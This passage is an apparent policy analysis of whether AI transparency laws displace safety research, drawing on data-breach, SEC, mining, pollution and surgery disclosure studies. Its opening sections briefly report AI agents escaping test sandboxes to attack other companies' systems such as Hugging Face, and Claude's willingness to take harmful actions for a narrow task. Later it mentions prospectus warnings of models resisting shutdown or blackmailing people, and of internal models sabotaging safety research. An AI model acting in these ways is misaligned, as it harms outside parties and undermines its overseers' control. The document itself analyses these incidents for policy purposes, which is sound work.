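The account of Irregular, an Israeli testing contractor, supports him. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said his staff had not set up the isolation as intended. He called the repair "very straightforward" and said the company made it the same day. Lahav has an interest in presenting the problem as small, and he has published few technical details.

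The argument applies less well to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at a cybersecurity company, distinguishes models that exploited flaws to get around their isolation from models that found a connection somebody had left open. OpenAI's agents broke out by exploiting flaws. Standard precautions such as blocking outbound traffic might still have limited the damage, but a more capable model is more likely to find a flaw that an administrator missed.

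ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic blamed the incidents on both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A properly configured sandbox would have kept Claude away from other companies' systems, but it would not have made Claude less willing to attack them.

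If Thallam is right about most of the failures, a developer's spending is a poor measure of how well disclosure works. A one-day repair barely adds to a security budget, yet it may prevent more harm than a large research project. His diagnosis could also support a safety floor, since a law could require companies to follow the known standards.

Thallam suggests that Congress could create an incident-reporting system. He helped propose a voluntary one two years earlier in *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024). The Irregular cases show how reporting could help even when no new research is needed. Four developers had incidents in tests overseen by one contractor, and a prompt report from the first might have led the other three to check theirs.

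Such a system probably cannot depend on companies volunteering information. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, expected voluntary sharing with the US government to become inadequate as transparency grew more costly for companies. A bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would make incident reports mandatory, according to Kornbluh (2026) in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*. Publicizing alarming accounts without investigating them carefully can also direct money to the wrong problem. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

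### What investors did with Anthropic's warnings

Anthropic's prospectus warned potential investors about safety risks. Its risk section is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also wrote that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify" (quoted in Kornbluh).

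Other warnings concern Anthropic's own decisions. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company told investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. It also said that someone could accidentally disable those safeguards.

These statements carry more legal weight than a blog post, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. That liability also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, so the length of the section partly reflects legal caution. A warning doesn't oblige the company to fix the problem, and the company can cite it if an investor later complains that a model was unsafe.

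Investors bought Anthropic's shares anyway. The company raised its proposed price from $70 to $78 a share to $83, and the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, 19 November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*. A Morningstar analyst quoted in The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) valued them at $92 and cited risks from slowing growth, the cost of developing and running models, competition and the uncertain economics of AI.

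The price does not prove that investors ignored safety, because they had known about the incidents since the summer and might have paid more for a company without them. But a successful offering gives managers little reason to think that better safety would have raised more money. Investors could even push companies to be less cautious. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might criticise Anthropic as slow and too safe.

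On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep investing in alignment and other safety research. He also said the company would pace its training and releases for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times. He gave no budget and no test for that confidence, so the promise would be hard to enforce. Anthropic also raised about $79.4 billion in the offering, so it could afford to expand its safety research whether or not disclosure had given it a reason to.

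### Models used only inside companies

Disclosure rules concentrate on models that companies release, but developers also use powerful models internally to write code, generate training data and do AI research. A model used this way could damage safety research or insert flaws into its successor before the public knows the model exists. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that developers often had not switched on safeguards for internal models. He also warned that published tests may not reflect how companies use their models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

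SB 53 requires confidential quarterly summaries of internal risk, and the EU's code of practice calls for a description of internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies exactly what developers should disclose. They propose questions about an internal model's abilities, uses, safeguards and oversight, such as how long it works without human direction and what share of changes to the developer's training process a human expert reviews. A regulator could compare the answers over time to see whether oversight is keeping up with the models' growing role.

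Publishing every answer could make the company less secure. A hacker or a misaligned model could use a detailed account of its monitoring to avoid detection. News that a developer had moved much of its computing power to internal research might also lead rivals to speed up. Charnock and colleagues recommend short public summaries, with sensitive details going to regulators or trusted auditors under confidentiality agreements. Information about the company's plans could become public after a delay.

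Deciding what to disclose is especially difficult for security. *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (Gupta, December 2026) relays a Financial Times report that security reviews put both companies at or below the third of five levels defined by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Level 3 should stop ordinary criminals but may not stop skilled hackers working for a government. Publishing the rating pressures the companies to improve and also tells foreign governments that an attack might succeed, though it reveals much less than a list of specific flaws would.

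Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, said that better protection would require isolated systems and tighter limits on staff access, which could slow model development. A developer that keeps its weaknesses confidential feels little pressure from customers or investors to accept that delay. The pressure would have to come from the officials who receive its reports, and they can apply it only if they have the expertise to understand the reports and the power to demand changes.

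## What happened to investment when other industries had to disclose?

Companies in other industries usually put somewhat more effort into a problem once they had to disclose it. The gains were mostly small, and some existed only on paper. Computer security is the field closest to AI, but the best evidence of a real improvement comes from mining. Very few researchers checked whether the extra effort reduced other safety work, so the evidence can test only part of the displacement claim.

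### Data-breach laws and security spending

In September 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell customers when someone had stolen their data. Every other state had a similar law by 2018. According to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024), the usual theory is that such laws increase security spending because managers expect customers to stop buying from a company that loses their data.

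Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, tested the effect of California's law by checking which versions of web server software companies ran. This software delivers a company's web pages, and old versions contain known flaws, so a company that updates promptly is harder to hack. Servers report their version number to visitors' computers, and the Internet Archive had saved these numbers for years. He compared companies in California with companies elsewhere, using the same difference-in-differences method as the GDPR studies. He chose local businesses such as restaurants, florists and clinics because those outside California would have few Californian customers and little reason to react to the law.

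The law led California companies to use server software that was 1.7% to 2.7% newer. The average software was about a year and a half old, so the gain was only ten to fifteen days. Companies with more than 250 employees gained about six weeks. Companies using Microsoft's server showed no significant change, but the data included only major new versions of that program and would have missed small security updates.

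Ten days makes very little difference to security. Murciano-Goroff's regression implies that software 2.7% newer is associated with odds of a break-in less than 0.5% lower. The age of software is also an indirect measure of investment, since updates usually take staff time but no money. Only California had the law, so something else that happened there in those years could have caused a difference this small.

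Evidence on spending is more favourable to disclosure. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* reports that companies became more likely to increase cybersecurity investment after the state laws passed. Their cost of equity, the return that shareholders demand, also fell, though by less at companies that had already acted to reduce their cyber risk. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* finds that cyber-related investment rose at companies in states with stricter laws and at companies with a higher risk of a breach. Companies that did not invest more became more likely to suffer a breach.

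After breach disclosure laws passed, companies held more cash in case of a breach, and those that suffered one cut their investment, according to *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management*. A breach may be expensive even if the company does not have to announce it, so the laws did not necessarily cause those cuts.

Exemptions can also determine where security money goes. Many notification laws do not require a notice if the stolen data was encrypted. Murciano-Goroff describes an earlier study by Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, in which hospitals in states with notification laws encrypted more of their patients' data. Encryption makes stolen data harder to use but doesn't stop a break-in, so a hospital might qualify for the exemption while neglecting a measure that would protect patients better.

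### Whether the laws reduced harm

In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%. They compared states that had adopted a law with states that had not yet done so, using data from 2002 to 2009. Their estimate changed considerably between drafts. Schneier reports in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that they found a fall of only 2% in an earlier version, which used data up to 2007. In a later draft, they estimated a fall of 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. Stricter laws did not reduce identity theft more than weaker ones.

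Their data came from victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. A new law might encourage more victims to complain, which would hide part of a real fall in theft. The researchers found similar results when they allowed for newspaper coverage of identity theft, a rough measure of public awareness.

Few consumers acted on the notices. Romanosky and colleagues cite a survey in which 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach notification letters. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring it offered. Investors did not punish companies much either. Romanosky and colleagues also cite a study in which a company's share price fell by 0.6% on the day it disclosed a privacy breach and soon recovered. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach it disclosed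 in 2007, and a year later its quarterly profit was up 47%.

Officials may have been a more useful audience. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) studied each provision of the laws separately. He used a method called synthetic control, comparing each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states without it.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
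| Company must notify state regulators | About −10% |
| Duty to notify covers encrypted data | About −10% |
| Basic duty to notify customers | −3% to −5% |
| Customers can sue | −3% to −5% |
| Company must disclose even breaches it considers low-risk | About +5% |

These results also depend on complaints, and states that add provisions may differ from other states in ways the method misses. But the results are evidence against the idea that disclosure works mainly by embarrassing companies in public. Kesari concludes that provisions meant to punish companies by harming their reputation may even be counterproductive. The increase in the last row could be because people who receive many unimportant notices stop reading them, or because the notices prompt more people to file complaints.

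Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed notification laws. They describe these as precise estimates of no effect, which are stronger evidence than a null result from a study too small to detect one. Other researchers have found that breaches did fall. The disagreement is hard to settle because the laws change which breaches are counted. Romanosky and colleagues point out that breaches companies would once have kept secret enter the statistics only after a law passes. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) adds that companies with weak security may not detect their breaches, so some of the least secure companies have nothing to report.

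### The SEC's cybersecurity rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted a cybersecurity disclosure rule for listed companies in July 2023. A company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is "material", meaning important to investors. It must also describe in its annual report how its managers and board deal with cyber risk.

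*Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, by Haapamäki and Sihvonen, analysed 3,440 of the first annual descriptions, from 2024. Larger companies and those with greater litigation risk wrote different kinds of disclosure from the rest, but companies that had suffered cyber incidents did not. Investors and financial analysts hardly reacted, perhaps because they found the descriptions uninformative or had already learned anything important from incident reports. The study had no comparison group of similar companies exempt from the rule and did not examine security budgets, so it provides little evidence on whether the rule increased investment.

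Investors do seem to care about cybersecurity spending. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* finds that companies that disclosed their cybersecurity investments could then raise money more cheaply. The researchers used letters from SEC staff to companies as an outside prompt for disclosure, which reduces the risk that the result only reflects well-run companies choosing to disclose more.

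Incident reports can also affect companies that were not attacked. Research summarised by the University of Maryland finds that managers tend to put off security spending when they are unsure it will pay, and that better information makes them less likely to wait. Similarly, Anthropic decided to search its logs after OpenAI's announcement, although it learned more from the disclosure about what to look for than about the cost.

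Disclosure rules can help attackers too. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the attack. The four-day duty had not yet taken effect, but the gang was evidently trying to use it as a threat. Banking groups now want the SEC to drop the rule, according to *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026). They also want Congress to keep a law that lets companies share threat information confidentially. The groups may be protecting their reputations, but Kesari's findings on regulators somewhat support the view that information can be useful without being public.

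### Safety in mines

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. A few months later Congress required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, so the law only made them more prominent.

In a 2017 study, Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared mines owned by companies that had to report to the SEC with mines owned by other companies. Citations for breaking safety rules fell by 11% at the SEC-reporting companies' mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%, so a mine with 1,000 workers would have needed about nine more to produce the same amount.

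The lost output makes the improvement more believable, because a company that only changed its paperwork would have no reason to produce less. Disclosure slightly reduced industrial capacity and increased safety, which fits the weak form of the displacement claim and contradicts the strong one. Christensen and his colleagues also found that shareholders and mutual funds reacted, and concluded that greater awareness of safety probably caused the change.

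The main difficulty in comparing listed and private companies is that the Upper Big Branch explosion happened just before the rule. The mine belonged to a listed company, Massey Energy, so managers at other listed companies may have been more alarmed than managers at private ones. Inspectors also became stricter after the explosion. They inspected both groups' mines, but may have paid more attention to those of large listed companies.

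### Pollution that fell on paper

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a chemical leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Factories that use more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report how much they release. Romanosky and colleagues describe two studies of these disclosures. James Hamilton found that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose share prices fell most later reduced their emissions most. Companies with unusually high emissions in one year might have reduced them anyway, so the fall in share prices was not necessarily the cause.

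Reported releases fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1995. The inventory covered the whole country, so there were no similar factories outside it for comparison, and stricter air pollution rules also came into force during those years. Some of the reported fall did not happen. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton reported in 2006 that air monitors did not always show the large drops that companies claimed. For lead and nitric acid, the first digits of companies' figures also did not follow the pattern expected in accurate data.

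The reporting threshold created another false improvement. A factory that cuts its use of a chemical from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 may no longer have to report, and its releases then disappear from the total. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this could explain up to 40% of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts.

### Restaurants and surgeons

In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores had risen, customers had responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California. Supporters of disclosure often cite the study because it seemed to show every step from information to better health.

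Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the illness data in 2019 with more complete records. They found that California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state before grading began, so cases would have fallen afterwards anyway. Other southern counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent benefit. Restaurants may still have become cleaner, but higher scores alone don't prove it, because inspectors might be reluctant to deny a restaurant an A over a point or two.

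Report cards for heart surgeons had a more harmful effect. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates after bypass surgery, adjusted for how sick the patients were. New York's adjusted death rate fell by 41% in three years. But surgeons could also improve their figures by avoiding patients whose risk the adjustment understated.

In a 2003 study, David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite compared elderly heart patients in the two states with report cards to those elsewhere. They counted everyone at risk of needing surgery, including those who never had it, so surgeons could not improve the results by turning patients away. Hospitals shifted surgery towards healthier patients, sicker patients had worse outcomes, and total spending rose. The researchers concluded that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run.

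In 1998, Eric Peterson and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about New York. They found no sign that elderly patients had lost access to surgery, and deaths after bypass surgery fell faster there than in the country as a whole. They looked mainly at patients who had the operation, which makes it harder to detect harm to those who didn't. Still, the disagreement makes the report cards better evidence that selection can happen than of how much harm it usually does.

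### Financial disclosure and research spending

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess the controls that keep their accounts accurate, and larger companies must have an outside auditor check those controls. Critics said companies would cut research to cover the cost, and critics of AI disclosure rules now make a similar argument.

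Leonce Bargeron, Kenneth Lehn and Chad Zutter (2010) compared American companies with British and Canadian ones. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the American companies reduced their research and capital spending relative to the others and kept more cash. However, the act also changed company boards and made executives personally liable for false accounts. Executives who feared prosecution might have avoided risky projects even if the reports required by the act had cost nothing. The end of the technology boom may also have affected American companies more than foreign ones.

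Rui Albuquerque and Julie Lei Zhu (2019) tested Section 404 more narrowly. They compared small companies that had to comply and similar companies that did not, and found no sign that the section reduced investment. This is better evidence about the reporting duty itself, but it doesn't show what happened at large companies.

Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that some companies stayed below $75 million in publicly held shares to keep the exemption for small companies, partly by investing less. An AI developer is unlikely to give up revenue to stay below SB 53's $500 million threshold, but it might train a model with slightly fewer operations than the law's threshold of 10^26.

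Securities law also shows how slowly disclosure can improve. Graham writes in *Disclosure Dilemmas* that the first federal securities laws, of 1933 and 1934, did not initially provide for standardised reports and left out railways and banks. Reports improved as investors came to rely on them, accountants and rating agencies gained a stake in their quality, and later crises led Congress to strengthen the rules. She expects AI transparency to need a similarly long commitment.

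Governments can reverse this progress. The SEC (2026) has proposed abolishing its climate disclosure rules, which never took effect because of lawsuits. Its chair, Paul Atkins, says disclosure rules should avoid "the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior". In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, he also argues that long reports can hide important information from investors and take up much of companies' time. In *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), A&O Shearman doubts that his reforms will outlast the current administration. Supporters of AI disclosure usually want to influence what companies do, so a law that relied on securities regulators would depend on officials who may reject that purpose.

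### Four conditions for disclosure to work

The results vary with whether anyone could measure the outcome, whether readers could act on it, whether someone checked the reports, and whether a bad record led to penalties.

| Rule | Measurable outcome | Readers able to act | Independent checks | Penalties for poor performance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-safety records | Injuries and citations | Investors | Government inspectors | Fines for safety violations | Fewer injuries |
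| Restaurant grades | Inspection scores | Diners | County inspectors | Inspectors could close a restaurant | Higher scores; effect on illness disputed |
| Surgeons' report cards | Deaths after surgery | Patients and their doctors | State audits of records | Mainly lost patients | Patient selection; overall benefit disputed |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Releases, often estimated | Investors and local residents | Few | Mainly for not reporting | Large fall, partly on paper |
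| Breach notices | Only the breaches that companies detect | Customers, but few did | Few | Vary by state | Small or no benefit |
| SEC's annual cyber descriptions | None | Investors, but few reacted | SEC staff can review them | Liability for misleading statements | No clear market response |

Mining met all four conditions and showed the most convincing improvement. Inspectors were already visiting the mines and fining companies, so disclosure was not the only pressure on them. The last two rules met few of the conditions and achieved little. Six cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and good results are easier to find where outcomes are easy to measure.

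Surgery met most of the conditions, but surgeons still selected patients. Mine operators have less opportunity for this kind of selection, because they cannot easily decide in advance which accidents will count.

AI rules can be judged by the same conditions.

| AI rule | Measurable outcome | Readers able to act | Independent checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content labels | Whether a mark is present | Viewers and platforms | Detection tools, with gaps | Substantial fines in the EU and California |
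| Safety frameworks | No common measure of safety | Officials, large customers, investors and staff | No audits required in California; annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | Up to $1 million in California for breaking one's own framework |
| Incident reports | Number and severity of detected incidents | Officials, and other developers if they learn the details | Possible if victims or logs provide evidence | Up to $1 million in California for not reporting |

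Content labels do well on most of these conditions but have the weakest connection to alignment or security. A restaurant's grade measures hygiene, which is what diners want to know, but an AI label doesn't measure whether a picture is misleading. The EU exempts AI-written text from labelling if an editor has taken responsibility for it. This encourages a particular precaution, as data-breach laws do in the many states that exempt encrypted data. A publisher might hire an editor to avoid the label, but that would not take anyone away from safety research.

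Safety frameworks most resemble the annual cybersecurity descriptions that the SEC requires from companies. Both explain a company's procedures more than its results, and companies have reasons to keep them vague, including the risk of helping hackers. Frameworks have two advantages. There are only a few large frontier developers, so experts can read every framework closely, which no analyst could do with 3,440 corporate reports. SB 53 also makes the framework enforceable, while describing a procedure in an annual report creates no similar duty to follow it.

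Incident reports have the best chance of working like the mine-safety records, provided developers detect the incidents. Kesari's results suggest that California's confidential reports to officials could be useful even though the public sees only summaries. The results also give a reason to avoid flooding people with notices about trivial incidents, since most consumers can do nothing about a low-risk breach. AI officials should be careful about applying this lesson, because a near miss in one developer's test can show another developer where to look. Officials could receive confidential reports of near misses without announcing each one.

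AI developers may behave somewhat like the surgeons, favouring tests their models will pass as a surgeon may favour patients who will survive. But avoiding risk can be harmless or even useful in AI. A sick patient still needs an operation after a surgeon refuses, whereas a developer that refuses to help someone make a pathogen prevents harm, unless that person finds another model that will help.

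The biggest difference from mining is the number of events. American mines report thousands of injuries a year, enough to detect a fall of 13%. If AI developers had a hypothetical ten serious incidents a year, a 13% fall would be about one incident, and chance alone would often change the total by three. Mines also change slowly enough for researchers to compare several years, while an AI developer may replace its main model within months. Researchers also lack a good comparison group, because the largest developers sell in California and Europe and are subject to many of the same rules.

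The mine researchers measured injuries, and the breach researchers measured security or theft, so both could also miss displacement of work that nobody had to report. The study of surgeons' report cards comes closest to showing such a loss, because Dranove and his colleagues counted patients outside the published figures. The equivalent in AI would be a cut to long-term alignment research that no safety report mentions.

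## What evidence would test the displacement claim?

Detecting a cut in research that no safety report mentions requires measuring work that developers mostly keep private and estimating how much such work they would have done without the law. Some data is public, but developers hold the most useful records, and there are only a few large developers to study.

### What each route predicts

| Route | Displacement predicts | The opposing view predicts | Observation that would separate them |
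|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Safety researchers do less research when reports are due and never make up the time | Lawyers, new staff or software do the extra work | Research hours per safety researcher before and after a reporting duty starts |
| Incentives | Developers promise less and move effort from unpublished research to published tests | Developers fix the weaknesses that outsiders can now see | Amount of unpublished research, and time taken to fix faults |
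| Beliefs | People who learn of a disclosure law feel safer and give less to safety research | They learn of dangers and give at least as much | Budget choices by people who randomly do or don't read about the law |
| Politics | Governments that pass a disclosure law then reject safety floors and research grants | Governments use the reports to justify both | Votes and grants, and the evidence that legislators cite for them |

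Some results would fit both views. If a developer runs more of the tests that appear in its safety report, critics can say the effort came from other research, and supporters can say that total effort grew. Only a measure of the developer's unpublished research would show whether that other work had shrunk.

Supporters also predict a sequence of events. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that standardised disclosures would first help insurers, auditors, large customers and investors reward safer developers, which could then bring in money for safety research. They value an AI investment as its expected return minus λσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the return and λ is the buyer's aversion to risk. In an invented case, a bank expects a chatbot to earn it $10 million, σ is $6 million and λ is 0.5, so the chatbot is worth $7 million to the bank.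 If a good safety report halved σ, the value would rise to $8.5 million, and the bank could pay the developer up to $1.5 million more.

If disclosure works this way, prices and insurance premiums should begin to differ between safer and riskier developers before safety spending rises. If spending rose without any such difference, something else probably caused it.

### What could be measured

| Outcome | Who holds the data | How it could mislead |
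|---|---|---|
| Safety and security headcount | Developers; outsiders can make estimates | A company can rename a team or count people who mainly build products |
| Share of computing power | Developers; cloud providers see part of it | The share moves when a large training run starts or stops |
| Spending | Developers' finance departments | Managers can charge shared projects to safety |
| Job postings | Anyone | A posting is not a hire, and internal transfers need no posting |
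| Publications | Anyone | Companies keep some research secret and can reword titles |
| Time to fix reported faults | Developers, and the testers who reported the faults | Many trivial faults bring the average down |
| Public grants | Governments | Officials can relabel existing grants |

Anthropic has published one direct measure, the share of its research computing power that goes to safety. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to see how developers divide their computing power. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety work received 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. For research led by AI agents, the share was 12%. Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion in half a year on computing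 for purposes other than serving paying customers. If all of that went to research and the week was typical, safety's 6% would be about $390 million.

News reports soon changed the meaning of these figures. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported that Anthropic dedicated between 6% and 12% of its computing resources, depending on the task, to "safety monitoring". But Anthropic's percentages covered only research computing, and they included alignment and interpretability work as well as monitoring. Research made up at most about 73% of the company's computing bill in the first half of 2026, since the rest went on serving paying customers. Six per cent of research computing would therefore be at most about 4.4% of the total.

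A single week is also a poor sample. If safety work uses 6 of 100 units of computing power, its share rises from 6% to 10% when a 40-unit training run ends, even though nobody is doing more safety work. Infobae adds that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a large model, so safety's share of staff may be higher than its share of computing power.

Shares are especially misleading when the total is growing fast. Anthropic's spending on computing is increasing fourfold each year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, safety's share could fall from 6% to 3% in a year while the amount spent on it doubled, so people could use the same data to support opposite conclusions.

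Publications are easier to track. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected the titles and dates of companies' research outputs, used a language model to judge from each title whether the work was about safety, and estimated how each company's safety share changed over time. It warns that Google DeepMind's list of papers is not comparable with the blog posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. A developer could also raise its measured safety share by putting "safety" in more titles.

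Job postings would not have shown a large recent staffing change at Anthropic. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. Mathur also reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were and how long they took to fix. If a developer takes 30 days to fix each of ten serious faults and one day to fix each of 90 trivial ones, its average of 3.9 days hides how slowly it fixes the serious ones.

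SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering most critical safety incidents to report them, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to METR. This already produces one useful date, and California could ask developers to add the date they fixed the cause.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments collect sensitive figures, such as how developers use their computing power, in confidence and perhaps as industry totals. Totals would protect commercial secrets, but researchers could not use them to compare companies that a law covers with those it does not. For that comparison, they would need each company's figures, probably under a confidentiality agreement.

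### Whether developers should disclose safety spending

Governments could also require developers to publish what they spend on safety. In *AI regulation*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2025) argues that companies have strong financial reasons to spend as little as possible on AI safety. He would make them disclose their total investment in it, explain where they use safety tools, and report how often people try to get past safeguards and succeed. He thinks this would be more valuable than any disclosure about what a model can do.

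Even a share offering may not reveal how much a company spends on safety research. Anthropic's draft prospectus, which Reuters reviewed in September 2026, did not state the amount, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It did warn that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers. This makes it more plausible that disclosure rules displace safety research through company budgets, because a company that has to ration those resources may not add more when a law creates extra work.

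The hardest part of such a rule is deciding what counts as safety. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* lists eight research areas that would qualify for a proposed 25% American tax credit, including alignment and security but also data privacy, fairness and human-AI collaboration. A developer that relabelled $40 million of product research as safety research could gain up to $10 million. The proposal tries to prevent this by requiring developers to spend more on safety than they did the year before and to publish their findings, with redactions where necessary. But a company whose whole budget is growing several-fold each year could easily meet the spending requirement without giving safety any more priority.

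Disclosure without a tax credit creates the same temptation, but a weaker one. A developer might spend $100 million on alignment research and another $100 million on training its models to follow instructions, and count only the alignment research as safety. If it cut alignment research to $80 million and began counting instruction training too, it could report a rise in safety spending from $100 million to $180 million. A published total also favours expensive work over cheap fixes such as Irregular's one-day repair of its test environment.

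Promises to devote a share of resources to safety have a similar weakness. Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that in 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. The pledge did not cover later purchases, so OpenAI could have kept it while safety's share of all its computing fell far below 20%. Haykel reports that the team responsible for the work lasted less than a year.

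A better rule would keep the definitions unchanged for several years and require separate figures for alignment, control, security and legally required testing. It would also need a separate category for work that improves both safety and products.

Someone would also have to check the spending figures. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so if the law also required spending figures, they could go unchecked.

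*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes that each developer log all its computing in a database and publish a breakdown by type of work. Dean and Larsen think developers could cheat a basic version, but stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all computing, the error could be larger than the entire share Anthropic uses for safety. The plan is also designed to distinguish capability research from everything else, so an audit might confirm that a developer had slowed its capability research and still miss a large cut in alignment research.

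### Comparing companies near a legal threshold

SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework only if their annual revenue is above $500 million. A company with $520 million may otherwise be much like one with $480 million, so researchers could compare them:

1. List the frontier developers with revenue a little above or below the threshold.
2. Collect each company's safety spending and headcount for several years before and after the law.
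3. Compare the average change in the two groups.
4. Check whether unusually many companies are just below the threshold, which would suggest that some had limited their growth to avoid the duty.

The result would show the effect of only the duties that apply to large developers, since smaller frontier developers also have to publish transparency reports. However, very few companies train frontier models, and the leading ones are far above the $500 million revenue threshold. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than 60 times that amount, so a finding about companies near the threshold might not apply to it.

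A badly chosen threshold could itself cause displacement. Anthropic has proposed a federal law for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). A developer with $300 million in revenue and $1.01 billion in research spending could avoid such a law by cutting $20 million of research, and it might cut safety research.

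### Comparing places and dates

The duties in the EU, California, New York and Illinois start on different dates between August 2025 and 2028, so researchers could run a difference-in-differences comparison like those in the GDPR studies. The table gives invented averages for safety staff at two groups of developers.

| Group | Before the law | After the law | Staff added | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
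| Covered by the law | 100 | 150 | 50 | 50% |
| Not covered | 40 | 80 | 40 | 100% |

The usual method assumes that both groups would have added the same number of staff without the law. The covered developers would then have grown from 100 staff to 140. They actually have 150, so the law added 10 staff and displacement is −10. But if both groups would instead have grown at the same rate, the covered developers would have doubled to 200, so the law displaced 50 staff.

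The same four numbers therefore support opposite conclusions. Figures from several earlier years could show whether the two groups used to grow by similar numbers or by similar percentages. The distinction matters more in AI, where a company can double its staff in a year, than in an industry like mining, where employment changes slowly.

The laws' different start dates are of limited use for testing the claim. Most large developers covered by New York's law will already have followed California's for a year, so a comparison would show only the effect of what New York adds. Illinois offers a better test because its requirement for independent audits is new.

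The method works better for the political route, where researchers can compare states instead of companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the think tank CSIS, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Researchers could record each state's research grants, votes on safety floors and the evidence its committees cited, starting several years before any disclosure law. States that pass such laws early may also care more about AI safety, which could hide displacement.

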